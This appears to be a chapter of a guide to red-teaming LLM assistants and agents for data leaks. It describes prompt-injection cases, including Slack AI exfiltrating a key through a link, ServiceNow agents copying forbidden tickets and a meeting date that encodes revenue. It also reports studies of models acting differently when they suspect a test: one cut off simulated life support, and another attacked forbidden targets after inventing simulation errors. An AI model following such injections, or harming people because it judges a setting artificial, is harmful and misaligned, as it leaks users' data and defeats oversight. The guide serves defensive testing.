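The permitted requests show that the search works for the other folders, but none of these accounts is allowed to see the board canary. If the canary never appears, the index may have left out the board folder. Before testing starts, the security lead should log in as an Alder director and ask the assistant for the canary.

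Suppose the contractor asks when a building site opens, and the answer ends with 4093817265. That number belongs to the personnel folder, so the leak is certain even without the logs. The logs help find the cause. If the search returned the personnel file, its permission filter failed. If a tool call opened the file, the tool lacks a permission check. If neither happened, the product may have mixed up two users' conversations, or somebody may have copied the record into a project document while building the data.

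If the number 6618204937 turned up, the repair would be to the forgotten sharing link, because the software followed its settings correctly. It would still count as a loss, since the brief bars both accounts from seeing any text from the personnel folder. The scripted cases should use other personnel documents so that this planted fault doesn't confuse their results.

If 5046729183 reaches any Alder account, the separation between tenants has failed, and under the sample brief the testers have an hour to report it.

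### Where invented data falls short

Even careful builders tend to make the people in their data too articulate. Alcobaça and colleagues compared Nubank's simulated customers with real ones. The customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of real conversations, but in only 22.4% of simulated ones. Seven experts who read a mixture of transcripts correctly identified 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones.

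The simulation still correctly identified the best and worst of four versions of the agent, though it swapped the middle two. Its failure rates were less accurate. The worst version scored 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 with real customers. Invented users may therefore be good enough for comparing two versions of a product, but the rates themselves are less reliable. For the audit, a tester who plays the personnel manager should write the way a busy manager does. "Whats the leave policy again" is a better test of a planted file than a full paragraph that names the document and the section.

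Unknown permission errors are a more serious gap, because a builder can plant only the mistakes someone has thought of. One remedy is to copy the live system's permission structure, including its groups, folders and sharing links, and fill it with invented documents. *Test your applications* (2020), from France's data protection authority, CNIL, suggests anonymizing any personal data in settings imported from the live system.

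Removing names may not be enough to hide people's identities. If only one person in a small office can open a folder, its position alone may identify them. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) discusses a related problem in *Synthetic data*, guidance now under review that uses the term for data a model generates after learning the patterns in real records. Unusual records can make people easier to identify, but the ICO notes that removing or disguising those records may make the data less useful. For an audit, the folder with unusual sharing permissions may be the one worth testing.

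A simpler step is for an engineer to query the live permission records directly, without using the assistant. An ordinary query can list every folder open to a whole company and every account with access outside its department, and nobody has to read a document. If the permissions belong to customers, the company can ask one of them to take part or start with its own internal use of the product.

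### Models that notice a test

A model may also infer that its surroundings are artificial. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected transcripts of tests and of real use and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rank the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the weakest model and 50% for guessing. In each company's series of closed models, the newest did best, so current models can probably do even better.

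Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to detect which transcripts came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from people trying out a model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

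A hostile message may look like a test to a model wherever someone types it, so a model that becomes suspicious in staging might also be suspicious on the live product. The clues to remove are the ones found only in staging, such as a company called Test Corp, a thousand files created on the same afternoon, or a tool that returns the word "mock".

It is less clear whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. It also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. Their result shows that such a change is possible, but not that it is common.

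Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put models in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat, then injected messages arguing that keeping the crew alive wasn't the models' job. Before the attack, Grok 4.7 called the setting a simulation in 75% of runs, compared with 7% for Grok 4.6. When the system prompt told the model to trust the source of the messages, Grok 4.7 cut off life support in all six runs, five of them after it had called the setting a simulation. Recognizing the simulation didn't prevent the harmful action. It may even have encouraged it, since nobody real would die, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

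The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem when testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, report that the model sometimes justified attacking forbidden targets by reasoning that the targets were simulated. It found some real errors in the simulation, but it also reported errors that didn't exist. In one case it miscounted a file's 64-character fingerprint as 63 characters and concluded that the fingerprint was fake. Souly and colleagues think these suspicions may have contributed to the model's behavior, but they leave open how much. In the institute's later *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most of the models tested questioned in a majority of runs whether internet services were simulated. They often treated the services as real at one point in a run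 and as simulated at another.

If the environment looks like a test, the model might refuse an injection that it would follow for a real customer, or follow one because nothing appears to be at stake. An audit could therefore understate or overstate the risk. This matters most for results that depend on the model's choices, such as how often it obeys a hidden instruction. It doesn't affect whether a report service lacks an authorization check.

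Making the test environment more like a real product helps, but more for some models than others. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, gave models the same system prompts and tool definitions as real coding products. Each model then compared pairs of test and real transcripts and judged which was more realistic. If the imitation were perfect, the model would pick the test transcript 50% of the time. The change raised that share from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for the newer Opus 4.8.

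In a second method, the model under test criticized each simulated step until the step looked more natural, and this changed the results. Sonnet 4.6 had refused requests whose harmful purpose was explicit, but it complied with some that placed the harm inside routine work. Testers who try only blatant requests may overestimate the product's safety.

Souly and colleagues improved their simulation by giving the model that ran it tools to produce details it kept getting wrong, such as file fingerprints. A staging environment should already have real software that produces these details, along with dates and document numbers. If the logs include the model's reasoning, testers can mark the runs in which it mentions a test and compare their results with the rest. The model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity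 distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined.

Williams and colleagues built the most convincing imitation so far from real material. They simulated the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using the original conversations, the matching code, past tool results and read-only access to online services. When another model compared a real ending with a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without those aids. Data protection law would make it hard for most companies to do the same with customers' files.

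### Real personal data in tests

CNIL advises against using real data from the live system in development and testing, because the company collected that data for another purpose. Testing with real data also puts it in more places and in front of more people. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner agrees that invented data is usually much safer. Its *Testing systems with real data leads to breach* recounts how the British retailer Kiddicare exposed the personal information of 794,000 people on a test version of its website. Some of them then received text messages inviting them to take a suspicious survey.

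European law does not completely ban testing with real customer data. Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault, then kept the copy for almost a year and a half. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, Hungary's data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forints after a breach. Digi appealed, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. Lexxion's *CJEU Rules on Purpose Limitation and Storage Limitation* reports that the court allowed companies to copy personal data into a test database if the tests are compatible with the purpose for which they collected it.

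The UK Ministry of Justice's *Using Live Data for Testing purposes* forbids live data by default but also allows exceptions. An exception needs a formal assessment of the risks to the people concerned and a business case that the ministry's security chief, the system's assurer and the data's owner all approve. The document also gives the ICO's position that a company may test with real or dummy data if it follows the law, but that dummy data may be preferable because it carries no risk to anyone.

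An audit of an LLM feature has a weak case for an exception that allows real records. The testers are trying to make the product leak data, every prompt may go to an outside model provider, and screenshots of successful attacks end up in a report. Real records are also poorer evidence than canaries, which are unique fake values planted in the test data, because a real salary may appear in several files or match a guess.

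### A small test on the live system

Nubank used simulation to choose which versions of its agent to try with real customers, and relied on the trial for the final answer. An audit can also move from simulation to the live product, but without involving customers. After the main test, the company signs up two invented tenants on the live product, fills them with canary records and spends a day repeating selected attacks between them. The sample brief forbids work on the live product, so this day needs its own written authorization.

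The testers should repeat the most serious attacks that worked in staging on the live product. They should also try a few that failed, because staging may have been stricter, and include some permitted requests. If an attack works only in staging, an engineer needs to find out why before anyone marks the flaw as harmless. A live filter may have stopped the attack, or the model may have happened to refuse that time.

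Testers should try some attacks only in staging. If a faulty search returns files from any tenant at random, trying it on the live product could bring up a real customer's documents. An engineer can instead compare the live product's code and settings with those in staging. When testers run the other attacks on the live product, each request should name the second invented tenant, and the brief's conditions for stopping still apply. When the day is over, the company deletes both tenants and checks that their documents are also gone from the search index.

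## Testing each route from an account to data and actions

An account holder can type a message to an LLM feature, give it a document, make it search or get it to call a tool. Testers should first try each route separately, even though many attacks combine them, because different code controls access through each route and the fix depends on which code failed. The examples here involve a contractor, a sales employee and a personnel manager at Alder, an invented company.

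### The paired test

In a paired test, one account requests the same record twice, first through the product's ordinary screens and then through the assistant. If the first request fails but the second returns the record, the assistant's route lacks an authorization check.

Suppose the record is a pay review in Alder's personnel folder that contains the canary payroll number 4093817265. The personnel manager may read it and the contractor may not. The full test has four steps:

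1. The manager opens the file in the ordinary interface, which proves that it exists.
2. The manager asks the assistant about the pay review and gets the payroll number, which proves that the assistant can find the file.
3. The contractor tries to open the same file at its web address.
4. The contractor asks the assistant the manager's question, word for word.

The contractor should repeat the question in several new conversations, because the model's answers vary.

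| Contractor opens the file | Contractor asks the assistant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | No payroll number | The check may have worked. The search log shows whether the passage still reached the model. |
| Refused | Payroll number appears | The assistant's route lacks a check that the ordinary route has. |
| File opens | Payroll number appears | The folder's permissions are wrong, and the assistant followed them. |
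| File opens | No payroll number | The permissions are wrong, and the index is probably incomplete or out of date. |

When the contractor can't open the pay review but gets the number from the assistant, the assistant is a confused deputy, meaning it uses its own broader access on the contractor's behalf. The document store checks whether the assistant's service account may read the pay review, but no code checks whether the contractor may. The service account has access because the assistant also works for the personnel manager.

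Developers can fix this by sending the contractor's identity with every request and checking that identity, or by giving the assistant only the contractor's rights during the contractor's conversation. Testers can also use the paired test for actions by trying a button first and then asking the assistant to do the same thing. This test would have revealed the flaw Kulkarni's testers found in report requests.

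The comparison works only if the refusal comes from the permission rules. A test of SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files within a company, shows how the comparison can mislead. In *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint*, Barradell-Johns (2025) describes finding a file with a name like "Passwords.txt" that SharePoint would not let him open or download. When he asked the site's Copilot agent for the file, it printed the passwords.

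Although this looks like a missing check, the permission rules allowed him to read the passwords. The account had a right called Restricted View, which lets a user read a file in the browser but not download it. However, every way of opening the file in the browser had failed, for reasons he was still investigating.

*Bypass SharePoint Restricted View to exfiltrate data using Copilot AI and more…* (2025) describes how Barradell-Johns later repeated the test in a lab. Restricted View stopped him from copying a document's text in SharePoint, but he could copy it from the Copilot chat. Screenshots and several browser tricks also got around the ban on copying. Barradell-Johns reports no fix from Microsoft and advises companies not to rely on Restricted View to secure data.

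*Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) objects that Barradell-Johns's first post reveals nothing new, because Copilot always works as the signed-in user and the underlying problem is poorly protected files. That fairly describes how the passwords leaked, but Barradell-Johns also found that a file read through the agent showed no recent view in its details, while a file he opened directly did. Administrators can see which files agents used only with separate monitoring tools. An audit should therefore check whether the assistant's reads appear in the records that the company's security staff watch.

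### The conversation

A conversation alone can reveal only what is in the context window, which includes the system prompt, earlier messages and anything the product carries over from past sessions. One attacking account is enough for most tests of this route, but testers need a second account with the same role to check that two users' conversations stay separate.

The tester first asks for something permitted, then asks plainly for something forbidden. If that fails, the tester varies one thing at a time, such as a claim of authority, the language or the number of harmless questions that come first. Each variation should start in a new conversation, because earlier messages, including refusals, affect the next answer. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending attacks through the application's own interface instead of directly to the model, so that the test includes the filters that protect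 real users.

To test separation between accounts, the second user tells the assistant a new canary number, for example as a customer reference. The first user then asks which customer references have come up recently. If the product has a memory feature, the first user asks again the next day.

Obtaining another user's message, or a password from the system prompt, is a violation. Disclosure of the rest of the system prompt counts as a weakness because the sample brief doesn't list it as a forbidden outcome.

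The usual false alarm is a convincing system prompt that the model generated but its developer never wrote, so someone with the real text has to compare the two. The assistant's output may also include a false message that it has switched to administrator mode, so the tester should check by repeating a request that failed earlier.

Ordinary code should control access by taking the user's role from the login session, whatever the user types, and by storing each user's history separately.

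### Uploaded and shared documents

To test a document attack, the red team needs one account for the file's author and another for its reader. If the sales employee uploads a file with a hidden instruction and also asks for the summary, the assistant should reveal only what that employee could already read. But if the personnel manager asks for the summary, the assistant can follow the same instruction using the manager's wider access rights.

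The paired test doesn't catch this attack. The manager is allowed to open the pay review in the ordinary interface and to ask the assistant about it, so both requests succeed and nothing looks wrong.

Before planting an instruction, the sales employee should upload a harmless file containing an unusual phrase, using the normal upload button. The manager then asks a question that the file answers, and an engineer checks the log for whether the search returned the file. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends this step because it lets testers tell whether the search failed to return the text or the model didn't act on it. Testers should also try files that the search is likely to rank low, since the ranking can bring up unexpected passages.

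Next, the tester puts a harmless instruction in the file, such as "add 17 and 26", without including the answer. If the manager's summary contains 43, the model followed the instruction. If the summary only repeats the instruction, the model may have been describing the document, which is a common false alarm.

The tester can then aim for one of the forbidden outcomes in the brief. After the manager's request, they log back in as the sales employee and check every place the data could have gone, including shared folders, the test mailbox and any record the employee can read. A violation is any disclosure or action that follows the file's instruction and the manager didn't request.

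An attacker can also mislead the manager without stealing anything. The OWASP AI Exchange suggests forging a document's author, date or source to see whether the system gives the document more weight. If the sales employee can upload a leave policy that names the personnel department as its author, the assistant may quote it instead of the real policy.

Some products also let users share prompts, tools or "skills", which are packaged instructions for an agent. Testers should treat these as documents too. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail and Slack. Malicious instructions in tools and skills consistently worked more often than those in the surrounding data, such as emails.

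Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's Slack messages, had a flaw of this kind in 2024. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker who posted an instruction in a public channel that had no other members. The victim had stored an API key in a private channel. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search put both messages into the context window. The answer looked like an error message with a link for logging in again, and the link's address contained the key. If the victim clicked it, the key went to the attacker's server. The answer cited only the private channel, so the victim had no sign that the attacker's message was involved.

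Slack first told PromptArmor that the evidence was insufficient, because all members of a workspace can search its public channels. The attacker's message was in a public channel, but PromptArmor's point was that the key came from a private one. A recording of the attacker's account failing to open the private channel would have made this clearer, and testers should include one with any finding of this kind. PromptArmor's account became public on August 20, 2024, and Slack (2024) deployed a patch the same day. Slack said that the attacker would have needed an account in the same workspace, and that it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

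The security company AppOmni found an attack on ServiceNow that didn't need a click. ServiceNow's customers use its software to handle internal requests, called tickets, which its Now Assist agents can summarize and update. AppOmni gave its test attacker an account that could file tickets but not read other people's, then put an instruction in the description of one of the attacker's tickets. When an administrator had an agent process that ticket, the agent called a more capable agent, which copied the text of a ticket the attacker wasn't allowed to read into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got an agent to give the attacker an administrator's role.

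The ServiceNow agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task, so a check on those permissions would have approved every step. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) lists the default settings that helped the attack by placing agents in the same team and letting them find each other.

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that it intended this behavior and clarified its documentation. Customers therefore have to protect themselves through their settings. AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors such agents, recommends requiring a person's approval before an agent changes a record or sends an email, and separating agents that can do harm from those that do unrelated work.

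For Alder, the controls to test are code that removes outside links from answers, a confirmation step before anything leaves the company, and a rule that withholds powerful tools while the model is reading someone else's text. The model's resistance to injection also helps, but it varies with the wording of the attack.

AppOmni also found a ServiceNow flaw that this kind of audit would probably miss. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow's API and Agents* reports that an attacker could impersonate an administrator without logging in as a real user, and then have a built-in agent create a new administrator account. Testers who start from valid accounts have no reason to attack the login system, and the sample brief forbids it.

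### Retrieval

Retrieval leaks data if the permissions in the search index are missing or out of date, or if the search code ignores them. Testers need accounts with two different roles in the same tenant, an account in another tenant, and someone who can change a document's permissions.

The testers should first check the search without the model. An engineer queries the index with each account's credentials and compares the returned passages with the permissions on the original documents. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends checking individual passages, because a search can return a passage from a file the user can't open. The testers then run the paired test through the assistant, since the application may add documents or switch to another account.

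Testers also check what happens when permissions change. The personnel manager can give the contractor access to one document, wait until the assistant answers from it, and then withdraw the access. The contractor asks again at once, an hour later and after the next scheduled update of the index, each time in a new conversation. The testers repeat this with a deleted document. In a comparison of AI assistants on protected SharePoint files, Microsoft notes that the sync connectors of ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise use the permissions from the last sync. Microsoft sells a competing product, but copying permissions into an index naturally delays changes to them. If a company updates its index once a day, a dismissed employee could keep access until the next update, unless something else closes the account.

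Some files have rules beyond ordinary permissions. A paired test would have missed the Copilot Chat fault of early 2026 because users were allowed to open the emails with confidentiality labels. Microsoft's comparison reports that some of the products it tested summarized files whose settings restricted text extraction. If Alder uses such labels, the test data should include a few labelled files, and the script should state what the assistant may do with each.

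A forbidden passage is a violation if it reaches the contractor's screen. If it appears only in the search log, the testers record it separately as a weakness.

Testers can mistake a permitted copy for a leak, for example if a salary from the personnel folder also appears in a project budget that the contractor may read. Canary values prevent most of these mistakes. Testers can also blame a search fault when a file appears in results because somebody shared it too widely, but in that case the contractor will be able to open the file directly.

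The control that should have held is a permission filter in the search code, which removes forbidden passages before the model receives anything.

### Tool calls

When the model produces a tool call, it chooses the action and often details such as a document's number or an email address. If the tool's code accepts those details without checking the user's rights, it can leak data or do damage. The code can also check the wrong identity, as when a file service confirms that the assistant may share a document without checking whether the user may. Testers need a low-privileged account and a second account that owns the data they are trying to reach or change. For attacks through a planted document, they also need a victim account with wider rights than the attacker's.

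Testing starts with a list of every tool and the button or screen that does the same thing. For each tool, the contractor tries the button on a forbidden document, then asks the assistant to do the same. An engineer then sends the same call directly to the tool's code with the contractor's login, bypassing the model, as the OWASP AI Exchange advises.

The direct call matters because a model that usually refuses can hide a missing check. Suppose the assistant refuses 19 of the contractor's 20 requests to share a board document. Someone who tried only a few times would probably conclude that the tool was safe, but a direct call would succeed at once if no code checked the contractor's rights. A direct call can also miss the problem if it takes a different route from the model's. In Kulkarni's product, direct requests to the report service went through a working check, and only the model's route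 skipped it. The engineer therefore has to send the call to the point where the model's calls arrive.

Testers should judge whether an attack succeeded by what changed in the system. Chen and colleagues checked the state of each simulated service, for example whether a payment had gone through. They found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits frequently carried out a harmful action and then refused the request, probably because they issued several tool calls in one batch. A tester who read only the chat would have recorded these attacks as failures.

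A violation occurs if the contractor gets a result that the ordinary interface would block, or if the assistant does something in the manager's name that the manager didn't request. False alarms are common because an assistant may say it sent an email when it never called the email tool. A forbidden call in the log doesn't prove a violation either, since the tool may have rejected it. The testers should look for the email in the test mailbox, or log in as the recipient and try to open the shared file.

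The main control is an authorization check inside each tool, based on the user's login. In a document attack, the user is authorized to perform the action but never asked for it, so the product also needs to confirm what the user wants, and should do so through a button in the application. Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which a forged email thread implied that the user had approved a transfer of customer data, and the agent sent the data out.

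Confirmation steps can also fail, because people will start to click without reading if the assistant asks for approval 50 times a day. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing whether urgent wording, confusion or approval fatigue can get a harmful action past a reviewer who would normally stop it. A colleague who plays the manager without knowing which requests are hostile would give a more realistic result than the tester who planted them.

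### A Japanese exercise on a retrieval chatbot

The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI Japan) tried its method on a chatbot that answered employees' questions from an internal database. It published the results as a sample final report, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025). The employees used the chatbot for security work, and the information to protect was internal know-how and personal data. The exercise assumed that the database already contained a confidential file registered by mistake and a file contaminated by an attacker, so that the attacks would have something to find.

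The team wrote seven risk scenarios, each describing a harm and its consequences for the business, and turned each one into three attack scenarios. These broadly followed a request through the system's input checks, then the model, then the output checks.

In one risk scenario, an administrator uploads a document that ordinary users shouldn't see. One matching attack scenario was to get the model to reveal the document's contents. A tester tried this by asking the chatbot to summarize documents with confidentiality markings, and it did. A second request, for documents with unusual security settings, also worked. The system treated confidential files like any others because nothing had checked their markings when they entered the database.

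The team scored the flaw as medium for both impact and feasibility, which gave it four points on a scale from two to six. That score meant fixing the flaw in the current system or when the company next replaced the system. The suggested repairs included scanning new documents for confidentiality markings and adding access permissions to each document. The permissions would be the stronger repair, because a scan misses any confidential file that its author forgot to mark.

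The team sent about 10,000 stored attack prompts to the model alone. It then tested the whole system with 61 prepared procedures, 12 that it had revised or extended, and 27 new ones. Six attacks succeeded and a seventh may have. The team grouped them into three vulnerabilities: prompt injection, poor filtering of confidential documents, and a possible leak of the system prompt. The clearest override of the system prompt and the possible leak both came from new procedures, so the team would have missed them if it had followed only the prepared script.

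AISI Japan judged the system generally robust and found nothing that needed urgent repair, partly because employees reviewed the chatbot's answers before customers saw them and no other software acted on its output. The report warns that the risks could grow if later changes removed these protections.

The team skipped the risk scenario most relevant to an audit from ordinary accounts. In it, a user's access to the chatbot doesn't match their access to documents, so the chatbot reveals files they aren't allowed to open. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's planning table, the test environment didn't manage access rights, so the team rated this attack less feasible and left it out. That was reasonable for this chatbot, since a paired test needs a document that somebody can't open. But the exercise provides no evidence about whether permission checks work, and a company with several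 tenants should test this scenario first.

### Checking everyone who will see the answer

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that only strict access control in ordinary code can reliably prevent an assistant from leaking data to people who aren't allowed to see it. The researchers work at Microsoft, which uses part of their approach in a product.

The main example is an email assistant. Bob, who can't read Alice's files, sends her a meeting request with a hidden instruction for her assistant to look up a project's revenue and suggest a date that encodes the figure. The revenue is $7 million, so the assistant drafts a friendly reply proposing May 7. Alice checks the draft, sees an ordinary date and sends it. A filter that looks for financial figures would also miss the leak.

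Bhatt and colleagues review input filters, output filters and systems that commit the assistant to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, and conclude that none of these guarantees protection. Alice's manager might legitimately ask for the same revenue figure, so whether a request is malicious depends on who will receive the answer, not on how the request is worded.

They therefore want code to check the permissions of everyone involved before any document reaches the model. When Alice replies to Bob, the assistant may use only documents that both of them can read, unless it asks Alice and she consents to others. If it sends emails without her review, it must leave those other documents out. If Charlie is copied in, the code checks his permissions too. In a shared document, it checks the permissions of everyone who can read that document.

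The same principle applies to fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on its own documents. A fine-tuned model can reveal what it learned, so Bhatt and colleagues would let someone use it only if that person may read every document in its training data. A company must then choose between training on more documents and letting more people use the model. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning uses their first method for balancing the two.

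Their rule would have stopped the ServiceNow attack. The attacker could read the ticket the agent was updating, so code that checked all of the ticket's readers would have kept the forbidden text out. The rule would help against the Slack attack only if the developers counted people who wrote the retrieved text as participants, because the victim alone asked the question and received the answer, and the attacker had only written one of the messages the search returned. An answer based on 20 people's messages could then use only what all 20 may read, which might be very little.

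This loss of usefulness is the strongest practical objection to the rule. A reply to a customer often needs a delivery date from a file that the customer can't open. The assistant must then leave the date out or ask for consent, and people who are asked often tend to approve requests without reading them. Alice might also approve the use of the revenue file without realizing that the meeting date will reveal the figure.

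The check also relies on permissions being correct. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that access lists can be wrong and can change. Even if code enforced the check strictly, Alder's contractor could still read the forgotten salary spreadsheet, because its sharing settings allow it. The rule does not address harm that involves no leak, such as a false figure in a summary or a contract that the assistant deletes.

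Even so, the argument is convincing for data that crosses a permission boundary. An attacker with an account can try a few hundred times to get past a filter that stops 99% of attacks, while a correct permission check gives the same result on every attempt. "Only" is too strong for everything a product needs, since filters and confirmation steps also reduce harms that permissions don't cover.

Testers can apply the idea even if the product doesn't. When the assistant drafts an email to a colleague, they can log in as the colleague and try to open each document that the assistant's search returned. If the product denies access to a document, the email could reveal text that the colleague isn't allowed to see, even if the draft looks harmless.

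## Repeating attacks, counting successes and checking fixes

Suppose a tester plants a file with a hidden instruction at Alder, then logs in as the personnel manager, asks for a summary and gets one that the instruction hasn't affected. The attack failed this time, but it might succeed on the next try because a language model's output is usually partly random. A success is more informative because it proves that the attack can work, though not how often.

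Repetition matters when the outcome depends on the model. For a missing authorization check, two or three direct calls to the tool are enough.

### What to log

Testers should record every attempt in enough detail for a stranger to repeat it.

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Alder personnel manager, new conversation | Permissions and earlier messages change the answer |
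| Model version | The exact version that answered | A product may use more than one model |
| Settings | System prompt version, randomness setting, active filters | Any of these can change the success rate |
| Full input | Every message, the planted file and the retrieved passages | A failed attack may never have reached the model |
| Full output | The reply, the tool calls and their results | The harm may not appear in the chat |
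| Verdict | Forbidden outcome: payroll number in the test mailbox | "Worked" could mean several things |
| Judge | Text search, confirmed by the security lead | Judges make mistakes, and some make more than others |

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends routing manual tests through a proxy, a relay that records everything passing between the tester and the product. This is more reliable than asking testers to copy their prompts into a spreadsheet.

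Testers can easily get the settings or the model version wrong. In its safety report on the model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic corrects earlier results from the security firm Gray Swan. The firm had labelled some runs "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without reasoning first, but a default setting had changed and the models were in fact reasoning. The same report describes a filter that passes requests resembling cyberattacks from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8. In one set of coding tests, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. A log that listed only the requested model would have attributed the successful attacks to Fable 5.1.

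Full transcripts can also show that a result is misleading. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, read transcripts of hacking exercises and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a published solution online.

The log should separate exploratory attempts from those made to measure a success rate. While exploring, testers change the wording after each answer and stop when something works, so "one success in three tries" may only mean that they stopped at the third. To measure a rate, they need to settle on one wording and a number of attempts beforehand, then count every result.

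### How a small chance grows

The arithmetic for repeated attempts is the same as for independent testers. If each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of working at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50, which someone with an account could make in an afternoon.

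CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, measured how repeating indirect prompt injections affected their success rate against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent worked in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The testers used the injections to try to make it carry out five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

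If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, nearly all would have succeeded within 25 attempts. But success rates vary widely between attacks, which the average doesn't show. For example, if half of a set of attacks work 10% of the time and the other half never work, the average is 5%. After 50 attempts at each attack, almost all of the working half will have succeeded at least once. That is about 50% of the whole set, compared with 92% if every attack had a 5% chance per attempt.

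Anthropic's browser tests show the same clustering. Its testers made 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios against Fable 5.1 without its usual safeguards, and 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. All 29 successes came from 10 scenarios. If they had been spread at random, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one. Testers should therefore report successes per attempt and per scenario, and list the scenarios in which attacks succeeded.

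The formula can also overestimate an attacker's chances over a long series of attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance, the rates would have been 38% within 10 and 99% within 100. However, a real attacker learns from each failure and can change the wording, which identical attempts leave out.

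Current models do much better on tests of this kind. Anthropic reports the following results from a Gray Swan benchmark that covers coding, tool use and control of a computer screen.

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. A model with a low average rate can still have one weak interface. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it controlled a computer screen, where the rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

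### How much a count can prove

If an attack's true success rate were 5%, the chance of it failing 60 times in a row would be about 4.6% (0.95^60). Testers who see 60 straight failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 5%. They can't say that it is zero, and a 5% chance per attempt is a serious risk if the attacker can keep trying.

When no attempts succeed, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper limit on the attack's success rate. The limit is about 1% after 300 attempts and about 0.1% after 3,000. The sample brief allows 5,000 requests a day, which is enough for 300 attempts at a single-message attack. If each attempt needs a conversation of 20 messages, 300 attempts would take 6,000 requests, more than a day's allowance.

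When some attempts succeed, testers can calculate a Wilson interval, a range of true rates consistent with the count. For an observed rate *p̂* in *n* attempts, the 95% interval is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For two successes in five attempts, or 40%, the interval runs from 12% to 77%. For 80 in 200, the same rate, it runs from 33% to 47%.

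Kulkarni's four successes in seven variants would give an interval of about 25% to 84%. Even this wide range is valid only if the seven variants were a random sample from a defined population of attacks, such as every prompt that asks for the system prompt in English. His team tested the variants they thought of, so the interval can't reliably predict whether the next attack someone invents will work. The count supports only the claim that four of these seven variants worked.

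Sixty attempts with one wording of an attack are evidence only about that wording. Ten attempts with each of six wordings test the attack more broadly, but they can't be treated as 60 independent attempts, because results for the same wording tend to be alike.

### When the judge is wrong

A company that runs many attempts will probably use software or another language model to decide which ones succeeded. When the true success rate is low, even a fairly accurate judge can badly distort the measured rate.

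Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts truly succeed. The judge recognizes 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures. It will report 18 real successes and 49 false ones, a success rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 2%. In general,

reported rate = (detection rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)).

A company that knows both error rates can estimate the true rate by subtracting the false alarm rate from the reported rate, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Here that is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%.

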